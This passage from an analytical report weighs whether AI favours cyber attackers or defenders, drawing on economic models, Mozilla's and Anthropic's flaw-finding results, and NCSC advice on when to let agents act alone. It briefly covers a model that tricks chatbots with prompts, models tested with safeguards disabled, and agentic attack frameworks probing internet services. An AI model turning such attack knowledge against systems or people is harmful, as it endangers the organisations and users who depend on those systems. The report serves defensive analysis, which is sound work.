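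The OpenBSD case partly supports both of them. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about 1,000 times, for a total of under $20,000, and got several dozen findings. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, according to VentureBeat, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. The model had to be good enough to identify the flaw, and Anthropic still had to pay for many unsuccessful runs.

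Spending more on inference can sometimes make up for a weaker model, but it can take much more money. VentureBeat reports that in a test of writing exploits for Firefox, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. If both models were given the same number of attempts, Opus would need about 90 times as many to match Mythos. Opus cost a fifth as much per token, so if both used a similar number of tokens per attempt, matching Mythos with Opus would cost about 18 times as much.

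Extra spending on a good model also brings diminishing returns. AISI researchers found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in the budget brought a similar gain. Under that rule, a side that spends 20 per cent more than its opponent gets only about 8 per cent of the gain from a tenfold increase, so the higher bidder is far from certain to win. More spending also adds little if a model already succeeds almost every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model solved AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, though AISI had disabled its safeguards.

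So a narrower version of Breunig's claim still holds. If two sides have equally good models, the one that searches more will find more of the flaws those models can find. Money also helps a side get a better model, since the best ones have usually cost more per token.

But in April 2026 money alone couldn't buy Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose who could use it. Sanfilippo therefore expects better models and faster access to them to decide the outcome. The advantage of early access doesn't last long. Crosley notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack within weeks. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its security tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A defender with early access has roughly that long to find flaws and get the fixes installed before attackers can run a similar model without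 safeguards.

### Whether the search ever ends

If Sanfilippo is right, a defender can make an attacker's extra spending useless by finding and fixing everything that a model can find in a piece of software. An attacker with the same model will then find nothing, even with a thousand times the budget.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a version of this. They study attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a chatbot, but the mathematics also applies to software flaws. Suppose a system is open to *N* different attacks. In each round of testing, the defender has a probability of at least ε of finding each attack that still works. The defender blocks every attack it finds, and no later change undoes the repair. After *t* rounds, the probability that at least one attack still works is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*.

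If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given one, 1,152 rounds bring the probability of missing at least one below 1 per cent. That number doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. The defender has to finish the testing before the attacker finds one of the attacks, but doesn't have to outspend the attacker.

The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can then eventually block any particular attack, but at every moment some other attack may still work. Most real software keeps exposing itself to new attacks because its developers keep adding to it. Pensar expects the problem to grow as companies use coding agents to produce software faster. Better models also make new attacks possible, even when the code stays the same, because they can find flaws that earlier models could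 not.

*Anthropic Mythos* (Blank, 2026) concludes that defenders who rely on traditional tools will have to keep investing at the rate attackers' capabilities grow. That follows if better models drive the discovery of new flaws. If new flaws come mainly from new code, a defender's bill depends on how much software it writes, and it could reduce the bill by writing less.

Majumdar and Chavan also ask how much a defender should spend if the attacker is watching. In their model, the defender first pays to find flaws before an attack and to repair damage quickly afterwards. The attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. The defender can deter the attack by making the search unprofitable, which may cost much less than the attacker could spend. Faster repair helps even when it doesn't make a break-in less likely, because the attacker has less time to profit from it.

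### One target against ten thousand

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, argues that AI could favour attackers because a defender usually has more than one system to search. Conventional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, so automation has tended to help defenders, who have many machines to protect. Inference, however, costs money for each system searched. If the best results take a lot of inference, the cost of defence grows with the attack surface, while an attacker pays only for the part it chooses to examine.

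Suppose an agent can thoroughly examine a system for $100, and an organisation has 10,000 systems. Examining all of them once costs the organisation $1 million. An attacker using the same model at the same price can examine the 50 that look most promising for $5,000, which is 200 times less. If the organisation can afford only $100,000, it can examine a tenth of its systems, and an attacker who picks one at random has a 90 per cent chance of picking one that the organisation hasn't checked.

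Cheaper tokens leave that ratio unchanged but lower the defender's bill. At $1 per system, the organisation could examine all its systems for $10,000. Withers points out that the price of any given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. But the newest models have continued to cost tens of dollars per million output tokens. The coverage problem is therefore worst for a defender who needs to run the newest model on every system because attackers might use it against any of them.

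Withers thinks AI-enabled tools currently tend to favour defenders slightly. He gives more space to the possibility that they favour attackers because it would be so disruptive, "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger". The problem depends on how much future tools gain from extra inference, and he considers it most relevant to attackers with plenty of money and a strong motive. He also assumes that complex software contains an almost inexhaustible supply of flaws. But if Sanfilippo is right that each model runs out of flaws to find, defenders would at least know when they can stop searching.

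The example also makes the defender's job look harder than it often is. An organisation's 10,000 systems may include 6,000 laptops with identical software, and an agent needs to examine that software only once (though differences in settings can matter). Defenders also already know how their systems fit together and which old programs staff avoid changing, while an outside attacker has to discover this. Pensar, which sells a service built on this idea, argues that giving an agent this information narrows its search and saves tokens. The reasoning is sound. If inside knowledge cut the cost of examining each system to $10, the organisation's bill would fall from $1 million to $100,000.

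Pensar also thinks defenders should worry about attackers as a group. A thousand people who each spend $1,000 on agents will together examine much of an organisation's attack surface, even if they never coordinate. Their combined budget is $1 million, the same as the organisation's bill in the example. They will waste much of it repeating each other's work, whereas the organisation has to examine each system only once.

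Whatever attackers spend, an organisation still has to decide whether the $1 million is worth spending. Economists often start from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A breach has probability *v* and would cost the organisation *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability to *S*(*z*). The best amount to spend maximises (*v* − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*, which is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent.

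For the kinds of *S* that Gordon and Loeb considered, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. The limit can be seen in one of their cases, where each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. If the first dollar reduces the expected loss by *x* dollars, and *x* is greater than 1, the best amount is (ln *x*)/*x* of the expected loss, and that fraction peaks at 1/e. An organisation with a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million breach should therefore spend at most about $37,000, even if attackers are willing to spend more. By the same rule, the $1 million examination makes sense only for an organisation whose expected loss is at least $2.7 million.

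### When both sides invest

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds an attacker who responds to what the defender does. The probability of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀·*h*(*a*) / [*q*₀·*h*(*a*) + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ(*a*)·*d*·*s*)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *q*₀ is the probability of a breach when neither side uses AI.
- *a* and *d* are the intensities with which the attacker and the defender use AI.
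- *h*(*a*) is the boost that AI gives the attack. It starts at 1 and rises with *a*, but more and more slowly.
- δ(*a*) is the effectiveness of each unit of defensive AI. It falls as *a* rises, because attackers use their own AI to evade the defences they meet.
- *s* is the strength of the signals, such as logs and alerts, that the defender's AI has to work with.

The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds of a breach, *q*/(1 − *q*), equal the original odds multiplied by *h*(*a*) and divided by 1 + δ(*a*)·*d*·*s*. AI therefore helps the attacker in two ways, by increasing the multiplier and reducing the divisor.

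As an illustration, take *q*₀ = 0.2, *h* = √(1 + *a*), δ = 1/(1 + 0.5*a*) and *s* = 1. Bono doesn't estimate any of these from data.

| Attacker's *a* | Defender's *d* | Odds multiplied by | Odds divided by | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.22 |

When both sides invest at an intensity of 3, the risk is almost the same as when neither does. The defender's investment still helps, because without it the risk would be 0.33. But it divides the odds by only 2.2 against an attacker that has adapted, compared with 4 against an attacker without AI. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount. If both sides increase their intensity to 8, the defender ends up slightly worse off than before anyone had AI, though that result depends on the functions chosen here.

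In Bono's model, *a* and *d* measure how intensively the attacker and defender use AI. Each has its own cost per unit, so two sides that are both at 3 may spend different amounts. Against an attacker at 3, the defender in this example needs an intensity of 2.5 to bring the risk back to 0.20. That might cost less than the attacker spends or, if the defender has 10,000 systems to cover, far more. The model supports the idea that each side's best investment depends on the other's, but it doesn't imply that the defender has to spend more than the attacker.

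Bono also makes Breunig's point about the value of an exploit more precise by showing that a rational attacker never spends more on AI than a successful breach is worth, and can spend much less. In Bono's simulations, attackers who gain little from adapting to the defences give up on AI once the defender has invested a moderate amount. When attackers gain a lot from adapting, both sides keep investing heavily and end up in a stalemate.

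Bono offers a proof that, under certain conditions on *h* and δ, the race has at most one such resting point where both sides invest. The proof has a gap because it has the attacker choose *a* while anticipating the defender's response. That would suit an attacker who moves first, but in the model both sides choose at the same time. Bono also proves that the two sides will reach the resting point from any starting position, but this result depends on there being only one. Until someone closes the gap, it is safer to treat a single, stable outcome in the model as plausible rather than established.

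### Shared signals and redirected attacks

Bono's main result is about *s*, the signals. A company has many attack surfaces, such as email, laptops, cloud accounts and web servers, and a limited capacity to interpret the signals from them. If it divides that capacity equally among *N* surfaces, each gets *s*/*N*. But a strange login to a cloud account means more to a defender who also knows that the same employee just opened a suspicious email. Bono represents this linking of signals with a number γ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), which raises the effective signal on each surface to *s*(1 + γ(*N* − 1))/*N*.

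With ten surfaces, each surface has a tenth of the full signal if the company's security data is not linked, 55 per cent with half linking and all of it with complete linking. If both sides in the earlier example stay at an intensity of 3, the probability of a breach on each surface is 0.31 with no linking, 0.23 with half and 0.19 with complete linking. On these assumptions, a defender with no linking would have to use ten times as much AI, raising its intensity from 3 to 30, to lower the probability to 0.19.

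This result is proved, and the proof needs little more than substitution into the formula. With complete linking, the effect of a little more defence relative to a little more attack doesn't depend on the number of surfaces. With none, the effect of defence on each surface shrinks towards nothing as the number grows. (Both statements assume that the capacity to process signals is fixed, as it is when analysts' time is the bottleneck. Bono also works out milder cases.)

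Bono's claim that complete linking neutralises the attacker's advantage from a larger attack surface could mislead, because the company still has more places where something can go wrong. If the surfaces are independent, as Bono assumes, ten linked surfaces with a breach probability of 0.19 each give an 87 per cent chance of at least one breach, compared with 98 per cent without linking. Removing a surface would still help.

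Linking signals may also push attackers towards simpler methods, because an elaborate attack that touches several surfaces leaves traces on all of them that a defender can connect. Bono proves that this shift happens beyond some threshold of linking, but the threshold's existence follows directly from the assumptions that elaborate attacks are profitable without linking, become steadily less profitable as linking increases, and eventually become unprofitable.

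Bono makes two conjectures about how companies affect one another, neither of them derived from a model with many defenders. The first is that each company has a reason to spend more on its own defences than is good for companies as a group. An attacker with many possible victims picks the one that offers the highest expected return, so part of what a company gains from its defences is that the attacker goes elsewhere. The second is that companies share too few signals with each other. Sharing would expose campaigns that no single company can see, but a company that contributes gets only a small part of the benefit.

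The argument about sharing is the more convincing of the two, since it relies only on the logic of public goods. It is less certain that companies will overinvest. In Bono's own formula, defence makes an attack less likely to succeed as well as less attractive, and if enough companies improve their defences, some attacks will stop being profitable against any of them. What a company buys probably determines how much of its spending only diverts attacks to others. An agent that watches one company's network may send some attackers to other companies, while tokens used to find a flaw in widely used software can protect everyone who installs the patch.

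## Why defenders may come out ahead in the end

Once everyone has installed a patch, nobody has to find or fix that flaw again, and attackers have to find another. People who expect defenders to win in the long run think AI will speed up finding and fixing flaws until attackers have very few left to find.

Defenders begin with some advantages. A company that makes closed software has the source code, while an attacker has to work backwards from the finished program. The company can also search new code for flaws before releasing it. If it catches a flaw then, no user runs the flawed version, and attackers have no patch to study.

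Defenders also build the systems that attackers have to work in, so they can slow an attacker down without slowing themselves much. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives password lockouts as an example. If a website locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords, an attacker can try at most 480 passwords a day on that account, no matter how many agents it runs. Lohn also suggests requiring a person's approval before a program can delete or encrypt critical files. Defenders can also run powerful agents on large servers. An intruder's agent may have to use a small model on the machine it has broken into, because sending a lot of data to an outside server could set off an alert.

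Large defenders have more data, too. Security companies collect records of activity from all their clients, and Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that this gives them an edge in training models to spot intrusions.

But most of this was already true before language models, and attackers still broke in. Anyone arguing that AI will help defenders in the end has to explain why defenders should benefit more than attackers when both have better tools.

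### Why more searching may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer such a reason. They ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more but the ratio between them stays the same. One of their models concerns the search for software flaws. A program contains *N* flaws, and each side's effort is the number of flaws it can expect to find, *A* for the attacker and *D* for the defender. The defender misses a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender doesn't know about. (Neither side can find more than *N*.)

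Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *p* of them. The attacker then has 100·*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 10 per cent, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has found one of those, which leaves nine. If each side finds half, the number rises to 25. At 90 per cent, it falls back to nine, because the defender has found 81 of the attacker's 90. At 99 per cent, it is about one.

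Better tools help attackers until both sides can find half the flaws, and then they help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground wars. A wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go round the shorter wall.

In a spending contest, the attacker's budget therefore matters less even before the defender has found every flaw. Once the defender has fixed 90 of the 100, only ten remain for any attacker to find.

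But an attacker may need only one flaw. At 99 per cent, the attacker still has a 63 per cent chance of holding at least one that the defender missed. Layers of defence reduce this risk. If an attacker needs a separate flaw in each of three programs, all searched as well as this one, the chance of having all three is about 25 per cent. At 90 per cent, layers would hardly help, because the attacker would almost certainly have a flaw in every program.

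Garfinkel and Dafoe don't think defenders always gain in the end. They expect missile defence to favour attackers at every scale. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has the same chance of missing, then doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit the ship. The ship could change this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which isn't practical.

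Detecting intruders may be more like missile defence than like fixing flaws. Suppose a company checks every attempted break-in twice, and each check misses one attempt in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, ten get through. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 get through, even though the company has done ten times as many checks. If the comparison is right, the case for an eventual defensive advantage depends mainly on hardening. Defenders could find flaws before attackers do and still have to pay for more detection every year.

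### What large-scale searches have found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example so far of a defender using AI to search its own software for flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, meaning that an attacker could use them against anyone who visited a malicious web page. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 flaws, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI, mostly Claude Mythos Preview, had found 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high-severity.

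This was a sudden change. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, AI-written bug reports had mostly been a nuisance only a few months earlier, because they were easy to produce but developers had to spend time showing that they were wrong.

TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Holley's reasoning resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes the view that the flaws are "finite" and that defenders can now find all of them. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. If so, Mythos was working through a backlog of ordinary flaws much faster than people could,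 rather than discovering a new kind.

However, the jump from 22 to 271 is a reason for caution. The two searches weren't equally thorough, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Opus clearly missed many flaws that the next model found. Holley's claim would be much stronger if each new model found fewer flaws than the last in the same code.

Mozilla got its early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that several of the roughly 50 partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

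Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software, with less encouraging results. A public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
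| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. But maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and the backlog has been growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the totals at 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches nearly five months into the project. By November, the models had found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, and maintainers had patched another 208.

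Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic said in May that many reports were recent, that it didn't know about some patches because maintainers hadn't announced them, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The overload seems real, since companies fixing their own code did much better, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could assign paid staff to the work, whereas many open-source projects depend on volunteers. But an open-source project can also work quickly, as the Linux kernel project did when it made a thousand or more fixes in a single month.

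The unpatched flaws may be less dangerous than their number suggests. Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Five findings reported in curl, a widely used download tool, yielded one confirmed vulnerability. A maintainer may lose nothing by ignoring a trivial or mistaken report, but someone still has to read it first.

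### When finding outruns fixing

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, and Anthropic's figures show why that can be misleading. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender fixes only a fraction *f* of those it finds, the attacker can use 100·*p*(1 − *fp*) flaws. The table shows the results, rounded to whole numbers.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes one in eight |
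|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

The attacker's position gets much worse only in the column where the defender fixes everything. The number of usable flaws peaks at *p* = 1/(2*f*), so if the defender fixes half of its finds or fewer, better models keep helping attackers until both sides have found everything. The one-in-eight figure matches the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by November. That share should rise as they work through the reports, but at one in eight, a defender can be very good at finding flaws and still lose ground.

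Anthropic now plans to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Models can write patches too, but they have to do it reliably, because a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack. Lohn thinks AI developers get more credit for impressive new abilities than for reliability, and wants funders and test designers to change that.

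### New code, shared discoveries and published patches

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but developers add them all the time. Suppose a program gains ten new flaws a month and its maker fixes a constant share of all the flaws present each month. The number left after each month's fixes eventually settles at 90 if the maker fixes a tenth of them, at ten if it fixes half, and at about one if it fixes nine-tenths. New code keeps the total from reaching zero, but a defender who fixes flaws quickly can keep it very low.

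That example assumes the maker fixes more flaws when there are more to fix. If it has only enough staff for eight repairs a month, the backlog grows by two every month, however good its search tools are. Garfinkel and Dafoe's forecast similarly depends on defenders finding most of their flaws, and finding them faster than new ones appear. Lohn expects AI to make this harder by increasing the amount and complexity of code. The best answer is probably to search for flaws before release, so that fewer new ones reach users.

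If an attacker and a defender use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender, who can fix every flaw that both sides find. If the correlation between their discoveries is ρ, the number of flaws that only the attacker finds falls to 100·*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ). With *p* at 50 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, that number is 12.5, compared with 25 if the discoveries were independent.

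Human attackers and defenders seem to have found few of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that attackers were unlikely to find the flaws defenders found, and that finding and fixing flaws therefore did little to reduce the supply available to attackers. A 2017 RAND study supported this argument but did not settle the question.

AI searches may overlap more. Five teams independently found the critical nginx flaw in 2026, and Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case described by VulnCheck, AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These overlaps are all between defenders, so they don't measure how often criminals find the same flaws. Some of the 18 may also reflect how long Anthropic took to report them.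 Still, if several defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably will too.

Finding the same vulnerabilities as an attacker helps a defender only if the defender fixes them before the attacker uses them. An attacker who runs the same model a week before the defender has a week to exploit everything it finds.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose each side has found 50 of the 100 flaws, with 25 in common. The defender publishes 50 patches, and the attacker studies them and learns of 25 flaws it had missed. Until users install the patches, the attacker can use 75 flaws against them, up from 50. Once everyone has installed the patches, it can use only 25, so it matters a great deal how long installation takes.

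The software industry tries to give users time to install a patch by keeping the details of the flaw private for about 45 days after the patch is available. This does less for open-source software, because anyone can read the repaired code. Browsers like Firefox can install their own updates, so most users get patches quickly. Patching takes much longer at the organisations that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes, which rely on old software and have too few security staff. Lohn recommends funding research into live patching, which repairs a running system without a restart, because administrators often delay updates to avoid the downtime.

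### Conditions for a defensive advantage

Lohn expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers if AI can do their routine work reliably and they can keep up with newly discovered flaws and methods of attack. The brief calls this advantage "far from guaranteed". In a longer report, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers nine arguments for each side and concludes that there is no single answer. For example, AI may make data theft more common while making it easier to keep a power station running.

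The worst case for defenders would be a model that kept finding new flaws faster than they could fix them. To protect against this, Lohn proposes software that its developers have mathematically proved to be free of certain kinds of flaw. No model can find a flaw that doesn't exist, so defenders could concentrate on the rest of the system. But in 2025, Lohn noted that only a few small pieces of software and hardware had such proofs. A proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, so an attacker might still get in through a careless setting or a stolen password.

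The National Academies say that defenders' long-term advantage depends on sustained investment and coordination. They have in mind continuous, AI-driven defence in several layers, with better testing and system design. Restricting access to the most capable models could give defenders more time, but the National Academies doubt the restrictions will last. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Security improved only after serious incidents led to new rules, insurance and professional standards.

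They also point out that nobody has an accepted way to measure what AI can do in cybersecurity. This makes it hard for a defender to know whether better models are currently helping it or its attackers. A defender can roughly estimate how many flaws remain in a program by comparing two independent searches. If they find 60 and 50 flaws, with 30 in common, the program probably contains about 100 (60 × 50 ÷ 30), of which the searches have found 80. But if both searches use similar models, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the defender will underestimate how many remain.

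## Why ordinary security work may matter more than defensive agents

Finding flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them. In the British government's trial of AI on its own code, departments used their existing procedures to decide which of the 407 findings to check and fix, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. People who put ordinary security work first think such procedures, rather than a shortage of AI, usually determine how quickly defenders act.

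The NCSC's David Chismon made the case for ordinary security work in September 2026. His *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems always political. An attacker mostly faces technical questions, such as whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. A defender may know that a server is too old to be safe and still need someone to pay for a new one.

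### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit runs or the malware contacts the attacker's server. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's argument that defenders often get no such signal. If an administrator tightens a setting and no break-in follows, the setting may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

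Suppose an organisation suffers a serious break-in every five years on average, and a new measure halves that rate. The chance of a year without a break-in rises from 82 to 90 per cent, so a quiet year is almost no evidence that the measure works. An AI agent can't learn much from results like that. This is one reason AI has made more progress in hardening systems, where it can test attacks on a copy, than in responding to attacks.

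A defender's mistakes can also do more harm than an attacker's. An attacker's failed attempt usually wastes a few tokens, but a defender works on systems that people are using. A patch can take down the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work from home, and a new firewall rule can block something the business needs. Either could cause the outage the defender was trying to prevent. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's computers and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they would have someone to blame for the mistake. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

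The political problems are mostly about money and permission. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats the NCSC's examples of getting a budget to replace an ageing server, finding time to take systems down for patching, and getting a firewall change approved when nobody is sure what it might break. A business has to fund defence alongside many other costs, while an attacker's only job is to attack.

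Faster technical work doesn't help much if most of the delay is waiting. Gerlach put the median time to test and install a fix at about 20 days. Suppose technical work takes two of those days and waiting for approval takes the other 18. An agent that did the technical work ten times as fast would cut the total to 18.2 days, while a manager who halved the wait would cut it to 11.

Heaton, a consultant who advises businesses without a security team, says a director can approve a patching window or a replacement server in an afternoon, and that no product can approve either. The server would probably take longer, because the company has to find the money for it. Heaton also understates how AI could help the person giving approval. If nobody will approve a firewall change because its effects are uncertain, an agent could reduce that uncertainty by tracing which programs use the affected connection.

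### Five tests for automating a defensive action

Chismon wants defenders to start with their own constraints instead of imitating attackers, but he doesn't reject automation. Woollacott (2026), in *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, cites testing applications before release as a use that is already low-risk, because the agent reports flaws to developers and never touches the live system.

For other uses, the NCSC proposes judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these criteria to two actions. Its questions are an interpretation of the NCSC's five terms.

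| Test | Question | Summarising threat reports | Changing a firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many systems or people could the action affect? | The analysts who read the summary | Everything that sends traffic through the firewall |
| Impact | How much harm could a mistake do? | An analyst may overlook a threat | Staff or customers may lose a service |
| Criticality | How much does the organisation depend on what the action affects? | Not much, if analysts also have the original reports | Often heavily |
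| Predictability | Can anyone tell beforehand what will happen? | Partly, since a model may omit or invent details | Only with a good record of what uses each connection |
| Reversibility | How easily can someone undo it? | An analyst can return to the original report | Restoring the rule may take minutes, but the lost business stays lost |

Summarising reports does well on most of the tests because a person reads the summary before anything changes. Chismon recommends starting with it. It would do less well if analysts stopped opening the original reports, because nobody would notice if a summary left out a warning.

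Letting an agent change a firewall is generally risky, but a defender can limit the change's reach and make it easier to reverse. For example, the defender could let the agent block a single outside address for an hour, bar it from touching the payment system, and have the old rule return automatically. These limits would also reduce protection, because an attacker can move to another address within the hour.

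Predictability is the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. In guidance reported by Information Security Buzz, security agencies from several countries warn that agents can behave unpredictably because they work through long chains of reasoning and interact with other systems. The agencies want organisations to start with low-risk uses and put resilience and reversibility before efficiency.

The five tests don't give a threshold for when an agent may act alone, but it would depend on how much money acting could save or lose. Suppose that cutting off a machine saves *L* if the alarm is real and costs *D* if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability of a real attack is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*). For an office laptop, *D* might be $500 and *L* $50,000, which gives a threshold of 1 per cent. For a hospital's records server, *D* might be $200,000 and *L* $1 million,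 which gives 17 per cent.

An agent can be very accurate and still miss the second threshold. If real attacks cause ten of a day's 10,000 alerts, and an agent judges 99 per cent of both real attacks and false alarms correctly, it will act on about ten real attacks and 100 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its actions will be justified, which is enough for the laptops but not for the server. If someone can undo the action quickly, *D* is smaller and the threshold is lower.

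Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. The NCSC is preparing a research agenda on this problem. Until someone solves it, Chismon writes, organisations can't just wait for agents to protect them and should keep improving their security "the traditional way".

### What the autumn's attackers exploited

Two months later, the NCSC had evidence from real attacks that agentic frameworks were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good practice could have prevented nearly all of this exploitation. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), a weekly newsletter by the NCSC's chief technology officer, quotes the agency's description of agents trying one internet-facing service after another in quick succession. Some services went down. In other cases the attackers gained a foothold, from which the agents continued or a person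 took over.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advises organisations on protecting themselves from these frameworks. Whitehouse thinks every organisation must manage its external attack surface, which means knowing which of its systems anyone on the internet can reach and making sure somebody looks after each one. Organisations also need detection and response ready, and enough discipline to cope with long attacks.

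The Record reports that Whitehouse had earlier told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws in widely used software. The NCSC suggests patching systems at the edge of the network first, then working inwards, and turning on automatic updates for all devices. But in September, Whitehouse quoted a warning from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that more frequent patching could cause disruption if firms can't adapt their testing and recovery.

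Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, attributes the growing threat to weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated and that attackers can now find at scale. On this view, AI has mainly made it more dangerous to leave those weaknesses in place, and the remedy is to fix them.

The November evidence supports that view for the attacks the NCSC has seen. But the frameworks were noisy, and the agency is less likely to learn of quieter attacks. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may put more effort into stealth. Good practice would also have prevented many attacks before AI, but organisations suffered them anyway.

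### Defences that cost the same however much attackers spend

An agent that investigates alerts costs more to run when attackers set off more alerts. At $1 per investigation, which is within the range estimated earlier, an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day raises the daily cost from $10,000 to $100,000. Some other defences cost about the same however many times attackers try.

Memory-safe programming languages are one example. C and C++ let a program write outside the memory it has reserved for its data, and attackers use such mistakes to take control of the program. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these mistakes by checking the code before it runs, checking each access to memory while it runs, or both. An attacker's agent won't find the flaws that the language prevents, however long it searches the program.

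The NCSC wants software makers to adopt memory safety and techniques that limit the damage from flaws, because patching alone won't deal with decades of accumulated weaknesses. Rewriting old programs is expensive, so it's easier to start with new code. Memory safety also prevents only one kind of mistake. It probably wouldn't have protected the government build system that let a stranger run code by posting a comment, since a program can misuse a comment without mishandling memory.

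Phishing-resistant login works in a similar way. Phishing means tricking people into giving away their passwords, and language models can write a convincing message for each victim. A passkey replaces the password with two matching keys, a private one on the user's device and a public one held by the website. At each login, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it with the private key. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature that a user gives to a fake site won't work on the real one, however convincing the attacker's message was.

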